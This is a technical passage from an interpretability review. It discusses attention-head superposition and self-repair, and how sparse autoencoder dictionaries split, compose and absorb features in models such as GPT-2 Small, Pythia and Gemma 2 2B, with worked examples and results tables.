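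A list of the heads in a mechanism can also be correct without showing what they do. One of the two tasks that Merullo and colleagues used is a much-studied one in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary got to the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to several groups of heads in GPT-2 Small, including "name movers", which copy the name that appears only once. Induction heads pass on a signal about the repeated name's position, but nobody knew what that signal was.

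Kissane and colleagues hypothesized from their latents that the signal is whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they changed the names and added filler text but kept the order around "and", and the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. It kept 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

### Jobs shared between heads

Several heads can also share one job. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed this idea, attention-head superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained small one-layer transformers on sequences containing "skip-trigrams", rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier, predict 4 when the current token is 1 and 5 when it is 2".

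One head can't implement both rules by attending to the 0, because what it copies depends only on the token it attends to, which is 0 in both cases. When there were more of these incompatible rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained how two heads can follow many such rules without error. The first head always attends to the current token and promotes 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. If there is a 0, the second head attends to it and does nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Someone who studied only the second head would conclude that its function is to suppress 4 after 1. Trained models divide the work less neatly. The researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word, since the two heads together solve the task exactly.

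A different toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) showed something more like superposition in the original sense. It had to compress five known attention operations into two heads, and the operations formed a regular geometric pattern. This happened only when each operation copied information between a few coordinates, and superposition mostly disappeared when the copying matrices were dense.

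*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, presents preliminary evidence from a real language model, an 18-layer transformer. They trained a dictionary of 100,000 units to reproduce the effect of an attention layer. Each unit detects something at one position and moves it to others, using its own weighted mixture of the existing heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each unit to a single head, the dictionary needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. The restricted units were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

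The size of the penalty and the drop in interpretability both suggest that many operations in this model span several heads, though some penalty was inevitable because a restricted dictionary can never fit better than the best unrestricted one. They may also span layers, since a single SAE trained on the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs with the same error. In Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition, the previous-token computation was also spread over several heads.

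### Splitting heads into smaller units

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to recover the smaller operations directly. Their method, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, trains a replacement for an attention layer to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. The replacement consists of thousands of small heads. Each reads a single direction w_v from the stream and writes a single direction w_o:

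z = a₁(w_v · x₁) + a₂(w_v · x₂) + …

output = z w_o

At each position, only the units with the largest z contribute.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active on each token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

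Groups of 64 units (in Pythia) or 128 (in Llama) share the same query and key weights, so the units are not fully independent. Each group is close to an ordinary head with sparsity imposed on its value dimensions. The researchers would have preferred smaller query and key matrices, but performance fell sharply when they had fewer dimensions than those in the original heads. It also fell when there were fewer separate attention patterns than original heads. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from one-dimensional pieces. So a head may be a more natural unit for describing where attention reads from than what it copies, though both results could also reflect the difficulty of training.

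Many Lorsa units are easy to describe. Given "36+62=", six units in Llama bring the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. For the first number, one unit responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In an automated comparison on Pythia, Lorsa units were easier to interpret than SAE latents in 6 of 24 cases and harder in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15.

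The group counted how many of Pythia's original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. Elsewhere, the paper says that about 25% of units are spread over multiple heads, which matches only those that needed three or more. One unit that performs induction for the word "you" is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7.

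It is harder to tell whether these units were in the network before Lorsa was trained. With query and key weights fixed at the original heads' values, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. When Lorsa learned its own query and key weights, it left 11.3% unexplained if they started at random values and 11.2% if they started at the original ones. Lorsa therefore matches the layer's output better when it uses attention patterns that the layer doesn't have. This would be expected if the original heads blend the patterns of several smaller units, but any flexible replacement might also learn a different way to compute the same output.

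The researchers also choose the number of units, and most of them stay inactive. At least three units in layer 6 of Pythia have the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses".

### What happens when a head is removed

Researchers usually establish a head's role by ablating it, but the rest of the network may compensate, an effect called self-repair. Researchers first saw this in the John and Mary task, where "backup name movers" became more active after the main name movers were ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) then found that removing one whole attention layer can cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have trained the network to compensate.

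Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, meaning the model's raw score for that token, without passing through later parts. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then changes in later components have made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. It was found in the later layers of models from several families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

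Part of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads taking over. Before computing its logits, a model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text amplified the rest of the residual stream 91% of the time. Using its average output did so 99% of the time, and using zeros always did. Zeroing another head in that layer could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been supporting that token.

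Self-repair also hides heads from the usual tests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by how much damage ablating each one alone does. Eight known backup heads scored 0.60 as a group, where 0.5 is chance and 1 would put all eight at the top. After the three main name movers were removed, their score rose to 0.94. The backup heads' weights were the same in both tests, so how important they looked depended on which other heads were missing.

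"Backup" may also be the wrong description. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads in this circuit already oppose each other in the intact model, so removing one exposes an existing balance. If so, a head that was always a counterweight can look like a backup that starts working only after the ablation. The paper treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value. All seven heads that followed its predicted relationship between dose and response were counterweights.

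### Do the same types of head recur?

Despite these complications, researchers keep finding familiar types of head in new models. The best documented are induction heads. Others include successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and 1 into 2, and copy-suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found Lorsa units for all three types. This is stronger evidence for the types than for whole heads as units, because many of the Lorsa units were narrower versions of a type, such as induction for surnames or for Italian text.

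Jermyn and colleagues found some of the best evidence that induction is a real category. Their dictionary contained many induction units, which relied mainly on the known induction heads and often combined them in nearly identical proportions. In later experiments on how attention patterns form, roughly a thousand induction units accounted for almost all of the effect, regardless of how many other units were available.

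But the same study found no clear boundaries when it grouped all the units by the heads they use. The researchers had expected many small groups, for operations that copy one specific thing, and a few large ones, for operations like induction that can copy almost anything. Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law at every level of detail they tried. This result concerns how much information an operation moves, so it doesn't rule out other ways of sorting heads into types.

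He and colleagues measured induction in Pythia-160M and got equally graded scores. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, clearly apart from the rest. The other four heads they identified as induction heads scored between 0.48 and 0.89, but a layer 2 head they left out scored 0.60, so which heads belong in the category is partly a matter of judgement.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same attention heads reappear when a model is retrained. They trained models of 26 designs, with 2 to 12 layers, from different random seeds, repeating the training 50 times for each small model and 5 times for each 12-layer model. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of every other model for the head with the most similar attention weights on a set of prompts. A score of 1 means the best matches are identical. In one 8-layer design, the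 average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly, and longer prompts lowered them sharply.

These scores probably overstate how similar the heads' functions are, because they measure only where heads read, not what they copy. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours more, which makes a good match easier to find. Heads recur least reliably in the middle layers, where they are most distinctive. Bali and colleagues conclude that recurrence is a matter of degree.

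How consistent heads are across random seeds also depends on how the model was trained. Switching from Adam to AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads noticeably more consistent in the deeper models and left the models' performance almost unchanged. So a researcher who finds a head with a clear role in one model can't assume that an equally good model trained on the same data has a similar head.

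## Why does the number of features change with the size of the sparse autoencoder?

A model's designer decides how many neurons and attention heads it has, but the researcher who trains an SAE chooses the number of latents. One latent in a small dictionary often turns into several in a larger one. If networks had a fixed list of features and SAEs recovered it, a larger dictionary would instead add features the smaller one had missed, and once it had them all, any extra latents would be unused.

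### From one base64 latent to three

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, named this effect feature splitting. They trained SAEs of different sizes on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of mostly letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

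One of the three features responded mainly to letters in base64 and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The examples that activated it most strongly contained base64 that decodes to ordinary text, unlike those for the other two.

These distinctions affect the model's predictions. The digit latent promotes another digit as the next token much less, because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token. A general latent for "the" in mathematical writing promotes words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". So at least some splitting reveals distinctions in the model that a smaller dictionary misses.

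Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A smaller dictionary would summarize each cluster with one latent, so the dictionary's exact size would not matter much. But they noticed that latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, and merging is harder to explain if a larger dictionary just shows the same features in finer detail.

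### Six latents or nine?

The example of three colours and three shapes shows why features merge. Suppose every input has one colour and one shape, and the network represents each of the six properties by its own unit vector, perpendicular to the others. A blue square is then like the activation (1,1) in the plane, and the strengths of its active latents add up to 2 in a dictionary of six latents, one per property, and √2 in a dictionary of nine, one per combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the sum is always smaller with nine latents, so the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss however weak the penalty is. In a TopK SAE that allows only one active latent, the nine-latent dictionary can reconstruct every input, while the six-latent one can't reconstruct any. Merging independent features into a latent for their combination is called feature composition.

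The nine latents describe the data better than they describe the network. Ignoring constants, each latent adds equal amounts of colour and shape, so no combination of them can reconstruct an activation for blue alone, even though the network has a direction for blue.

A network could itself have units for combinations of features. A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes a network with one neuron for each pair of shape and colour. A later neuron could then respond to any set of pairs, such as only black circles and white triangles. It couldn't do this if the network had separate directions for colour and shape, because black circle and white triangle together involve the same four directions as black triangle and white circle. If a weighted sum is above some threshold for both of the first two pairs, it must be above it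 for at least one of the other two. A network could therefore have a use for combination units, but the SAE's loss doesn't measure whether it does.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs prefer combinations. Their toy networks represented two pairs of features in two dimensions, and every input contained one feature from each pair. There were four features and four combinations, so the combinations did not outnumber the features. The SAEs still mostly learned the combinations, whatever the learning rate and penalty.

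The researchers were surprised that this happened even more cleanly when the strengths of the two features on an input varied independently. The penalty can explain this too. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 1 for latents along the feature axes and about 0.94 for latents along the diagonals.

A reader objected that the SAEs had made no mistake, because they were trained on points in a plane, and those points don't show which axes the researchers had in mind. Anders agreed that when the two strengths are always equal, the combinations are the real features of the dataset. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a dictionary can describe the model correctly even if it differs from the list of features that generated the data.

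The group also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. SAEs then found the original features more often, but not reliably. On such data, the original features have a lower penalty than combinations of them, so the remaining combinations probably came from training runs that got stuck before reaching the lowest penalty.

A different measure of simplicity changes when features should be combined. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations, in bits. Suppose that features A and B each occur on half of all inputs, independently, and that we record separately whether each latent is on. Two latents take 1 bit each, or 2 bits in total. Three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", are each on a quarter of the time and take about 0.81 bits each, or 2.43 in total. Using three latents lowers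 the average number active but lengthens the description. If A and B always occur together, one latent for "both" needs 1 bit, against 2 for separate latents, so combining them is better. The rule is principled, but researchers still have to choose whether to prefer short descriptions to sparse ones.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues measured what larger dictionaries add in a real language model. They used eight SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, all with the same training text and penalty weight.

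| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the error, by 18% at first and by 6% at the end. The number of active latents hardly changes after the first few rows.

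To find out where the improvement comes from, the researchers moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. An SAE's output is a sum over its latents, so each added latent adds one term. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They called the latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction latent, meaning that it mostly represents something the smaller SAE already covers.

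Bussmann and Leask, who published the method first, give detailed results for the two smallest SAEs. The larger of these, with 1,536 latents, has a latent for "make sure". The closest match in the smaller one, with 768 latents, is a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", and the similarity is only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. In the larger SAE, 657 latents counted as novel, and adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

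The division between the two groups is rough. When the researchers added latents one at a time, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered the error, as expected, but 29 raised it. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice, but 281 lowered it. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary.

Classifying latents by similarity can also make a combination of known features look novel. In the colour-and-shape example, a "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.707 to both "blue" and "square", so it just qualifies as a reconstruction latent. But a latent that combines three independent features, such as "large blue square", has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. The change in error is better evidence, but still imperfect. A sparsity penalty of this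 kind makes SAEs underestimate the strengths of their latents, so an overlapping latent might lower the error partly by compensating for that underestimate.

Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. They linked each latent in the smaller SAE to every latent in the larger one whose similarity to it was above 0.7, then replaced the old latents in each connected group with the new ones. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Most raised the error slightly when made individually, but in the full procedure, which adds the novel latents first, they lowered it on average. By alternating additions and swaps, they could move gradually from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

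Some connected groups had one old latent and several new ones, which is ordinary splitting. In others, one new latent matched several old ones, as a latent for "blue square" would match those for "blue" and "square".

Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, compared with 57% when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents. Retraining alone therefore can't explain most of the novel latents. The method also worked on two public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. However, the threshold that best separated helpful from redundant latents there was 0.4, so a latent with a best match of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a re-description in Gemma.

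### Taking "Einstein" apart

If larger dictionaries contain combinations, we should be able to break those combinations into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of their second-largest GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents, on average, to rebuild each direction.

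A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that such lists are informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the right latent from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 sampled latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

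Many meta-latents also closely matched latents in the ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from ordinary SAEs of similar size and retrained just the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are made of latents from small ones.

Another explanation fits the same overlap. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for punctuation and a larger one has separate latents for commas and periods. The two narrow directions will be similar, and a meta-SAE will find a shared component that looks like the small dictionary's punctuation latent. The network may represent punctuation and add details to it, or it may represent commas and periods separately, in similar directions because similar words follow them, so that "punctuation" is only their average.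 Cosine similarities can't distinguish between these explanations. Bricken and colleagues meant the second when they described small dictionaries as summaries.

"Einstein" also differs from "blue square" because colours and shapes vary independently, while Einstein is always a German-born scientist. A network that recognizes his name may add "German" and "scientist" to the stream every time, along with something specific to him. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and much of the rest could come from such specific components.

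### What a larger dictionary can change

The three things that growth can do threaten uniqueness, completeness and atomicity in different ways.

The least troubling case is when a larger dictionary adds information that the smaller one missed, as with "make sure". The smaller dictionary was incomplete, but a fixed list of features could still exist, with larger dictionaries recovering more and more of it.

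Splitting a broad latent casts doubt on atomicity, since a latent that splits into letters, digits and encoded text was not a smallest part. But if the network uses the broad category, the larger dictionary is missing a feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. Each new latent is easy to interpret, but none represents punctuation in general, so the dictionary is no longer complete. Splitting also casts doubt on uniqueness, because the two dictionaries cover the same inputs with different latents.

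Combining independent features makes the larger dictionary less atomic, no matter how well it reconstructs activations. It is also a more direct argument than splitting against a unique set of features, because the six latents and the nine latents reconstruct exactly the same activations.

According to Bussmann and Leask, about 35% of the latents in a larger dictionary are novel and the other 65% are similar to ones in the smaller dictionary. The 65% includes latents that have barely changed as well as divisions and combinations, so it doesn't measure how common composition is.

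### Does splitting ever stop?

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out mathematically what minimises the standard loss when the dictionary is unlimited in size, as in Bricken and colleagues' conjecture. If an activation needs two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing straight at that activation can rebuild it equally well with a lower loss. This is the blue-square argument applied to every data point. With enough latents, an optimal solution has one latent per data point, or one per ray if several points lie in the same direction from a central point. In this idealized case, the latents would list the directions that occur in the data, whether or not the network treats them as separate features.

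The same theory explains why broad latents disappear. If a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is, an optimal dictionary can't contain both unless their directions are identical. Making them mutually exclusive can lower the loss, either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by keeping the "dog" latent inactive on labradors, which is called feature absorption. So the absence of a general "dog" latent from a large SAE isn't evidence that the network lacks the concept.

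Even in theory, splitting can stop. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. Additional latents also stop helping once every reconstruction error is smaller than a limit set by the penalty. The theorem describes a pressure on real SAEs rather than their end state, because real SAEs don't meet its conditions. It assumes that each activation gets the best possible set of strengths, which an ordinary encoder may not find, and the number of latents that guarantees the result grows with the square of the number of data points.

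*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports an experiment in which, with a moderate penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty the number kept rising, and with a very strong one the SAE found almost nothing. The experiment used small networks trained on three tasks that each involved judging whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones, so the networks could contain only a limited number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the size of the 64-neuron hidden layer.

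The paper takes the plateau as a sign that the SAE was measuring the network's own structure, which is plausible for a task with a known limit. But the researcher also chooses the penalty, and the paper accepts that absolute counts depend on the SAE, so only comparisons under identical settings are meaningful. For a language model, nobody knows the right count in advance, so researchers can't use it to choose the penalty.

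Lower loss isn't a reliable guide to the right size either. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Keeping the dictionary small doesn't avoid the problem, because small dictionaries merge features to reconstruct more with fewer latents, an effect called hedging.

### Are there no canonical units?

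Leask and colleagues argue against canonical units on the grounds that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so no single size is both complete and atomic. The evidence for incompleteness is good, because each doubling of dictionary size lowered the error and the novel latents account for a measurable part of the improvement.

Their evidence about atomicity depends on another sparse method whose size someone had to choose. A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents splits "Einstein" into six parts, but one with 49,152 could give every direction its own meta-latent and leave "Einstein" as a single unit. Another meta-SAE, trained on the first one's directions, might divide "scientist" further. Any genuine division is enough to show that "Einstein" isn't atomic, even if the parts can be divided again. But the division has to be the network's, and this one may come from the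 meta-SAE, which is also trained to favor sparse descriptions, the same pressure that produced combinations in the first place.

The argument also concerns dictionaries of one size at a time. Bussmann and Leask built mixed dictionaries by collecting dissimilar latents from SAEs of several sizes and retraining the directions. One with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, mixed dictionaries have many more latents active at once. One with 10,485 latents averaged 110 active, compared with 44 in an ordinary SAE of similar size. Mixed dictionaries add more possible lists of features, and there is no reason to treat any of them as the correct one.

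Another approach is to keep broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) assign narrow latents to broader parent latents and let each child activate only when its parent does. They found that being active together is not enough, because it made a latent for words like "today" and "morning" the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" just for being weakly active on those words. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. A tree can hold both "punctuation" and "comma", but it gives each latent at most one parent, and "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square". The researcher also decides how many levels the tree has.

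Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to find canonical units, though they leave open whether such units exist. They recommend looking for other methods or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. When they used the single most useful latent to classify text on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset, which suggests that the best size will vary too.

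## How does feature absorption change what one feature stands for?

A latent's strongest examples may all fit one description, but the latent can still fail to activate on other inputs that fit that description equally well. In feature absorption, this happens to a general latent because a more specific latent activates instead. What the general latent stands for therefore depends on which other latents the dictionary contains.

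### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature absorption by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the new word. The probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction and uses an activation's position along it to decide whether the word starts with that letter.

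For each letter, "A is for Absorption" looked for the latent closest to the probe in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The latents classified words less accurately than the probes in every SAE. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents were usually right when they activated but missed many words. In SAEs with more active latents per token, the letter latents missed fewer words but activated on more wrong ones.

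One SAE at layer 3 has a latent, number 6510, that activates on words starting with S. It is fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. It still adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream, because it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words.

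Ablating latent 1085 on "short" reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other latent did. Ablating it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, and the gap was in the SAE's description of the model.

Ordinary splitting is less of a problem. Another SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and each has a simple description. Absorption can instead produce a latent for "starts with S, except for 'short'", a much stranger category that a researcher would have no reason to look for.

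To measure how common such gaps are, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents activated. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it.

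The measure probably understates absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the main latent activates less strongly but doesn't turn off. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the letter information to another token position.

### Why training favours the gap

We can derive absorption from the SAE's loss. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, with w₁ standing for "starts with S" and w₂ for "is the word 'short'". The second feature never occurs without the first. Suppose that 20% of activations are w₁, 10% are w₁ + w₂, and the rest are zero.

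One dictionary has separate latents with directions w₁ and w₂. The absorbed dictionary keeps w₁ but replaces w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

| Activation | Probability | Strengths, separate latents | Strengths, absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| w₁ | 0.2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Average sum of strengths | | 0.4 | 0.34 |
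| Average number active | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The absorbed dictionary is cheaper under either penalty. An ordinary encoder can produce it with

f₁ = ReLU((w₁ − w₂) · x)

f₂ = ReLU(√2 w₂ · x)

The term −w₂ switches off the first latent whenever "short" is present. For the input w₁ + w₂, the first latent's activation is 1 − 1 = 0 and the second's is √2.

Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the encoder of the first latent subtracts only δw₂, and the second latent points along w₂ + δw₁, scaled to length one, reconstruction stays exact for any δ from 0 to 1. On "short", the strengths add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the second direction. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for directions of length one, and shows that training also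 pushes TopK SAEs toward absorption because absorption frees one of their *k* places for another latent.

Absorption depends on the hierarchy. If w₂ could also occur alone, the absorbed dictionary couldn't reconstruct it, since that would take a negative amount of the first latent. Chanin and colleagues checked this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, it absorbed the broader one. Unlike the "blue square" combinations, absorption can therefore occur even when the SAE has no spare latents.

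Real features are less regular, and the parent latent may then only weaken when the child feature is present. In another run, the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent's strength was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when both occurred. When the parent's strength varied instead, the latent dropped to 0.22 on a typical input with both features and switched off when the parent was weaker.

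### What the latent now means

In the example, the first latent stands for "starts with S and is not 'short'". People usually label a latent by reading the text that activates it most strongly. That will not reveal the exception, because "short" never appears in that text. Finding it requires a separate test of whether the latent activates on every word that starts with S.

Absorption also makes counts wrong. The S feature is present on 30% of inputs, but its latent is active on only 20%. Someone who used the latent to count S words would miss a third of them and conclude that S words and "short" never occur together. Missing the cases that have their own specific latents could matter a great deal for a property such as deception, where a safety team wants to catch every case.

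Ablating the S latent removes w₁ from most S words but does not affect "short". Ablating the "short" latent removes both w₁ and w₂, so a latent for one word appears to carry general spelling information. Fully explaining how the model names the letter S would require the S latent and a separate latent for each exception.

Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answers by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. The answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, and the edits worked better with the smaller SAEs. Absorption would explain both results, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

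Absorption can change when the S latent is active without changing its direction, which in the example is w₁ with or without absorption. Two SAEs could therefore contain latents with the same direction but different exceptions, depending on which words have their own latents. Comparing directions would count these latents as the same unit.

### When the best dictionary splits, absorbs or hedges

In Dorrell's theory, the conflict between a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent follows from a condition that pairs of latents must meet in an optimal dictionary. Suppose we shift and scale the strength of "labrador" so that its average is 0 and its minimum is −1. On inputs where "dog" is inactive, the range of these rescaled values must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two latents' directions.

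If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, its value on those inputs is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions must be identical. After absorption, "labrador" is active on inputs where "dog" is not, and the range widens. With the numbers in the table, it runs from −1 to 9, which includes the required −0.71.

Splitting and absorption both make the latents mutually exclusive, so Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

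He tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using about 3,700 latents that were active often enough. None of the 14 million pairs of latents violated it on text like the SAE's training data. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on computer code or on French and German Wikipedia, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a rare latent for French loan words became active across much of French Wikipedia, including everywhere one grammatical latent was active. Whether two latents form a hierarchy can therefore depend on the text, even with the same model and SAE.

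Small dictionaries can produce a related distortion, in which a latent picks up part of a correlated feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this hedging in 2025. Suppose the example dictionary had a single latent and was trained only to minimize reconstruction error. If the latent's direction is w₁, the average squared error is 0.1, because the dictionary never reconstructs w₂. Tilting the direction 22.5 degrees toward w₂ cuts the error to about 0.06. Dorrell's theory also predicts that an optimal "dog" latent will take on some of the labrador direction if "labrador" has no latent of its own.

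Absorption and hedging both distort the general latent. Absorption stops it from firing on inputs where its child feature is present, while hedging mixes some of the child's direction into it. A larger dictionary can reduce hedging by giving the child its own latent, but this also makes absorption possible.

### Changing the loss to keep the parent active

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries inside one another. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes, each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only the first m₁, m₂, … latents:

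loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + …

The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that this encourages the early latents to represent general features and lets the later ones specialize.

In the example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the first latent. With separate latents, it reconstructs w₁ on "short", for a squared error of 1. With absorption, the first latent is off and the error is 2. The loss term for this dictionary therefore encourages the parent to stay active. But because the dictionary is narrow, the same term also encourages hedging.

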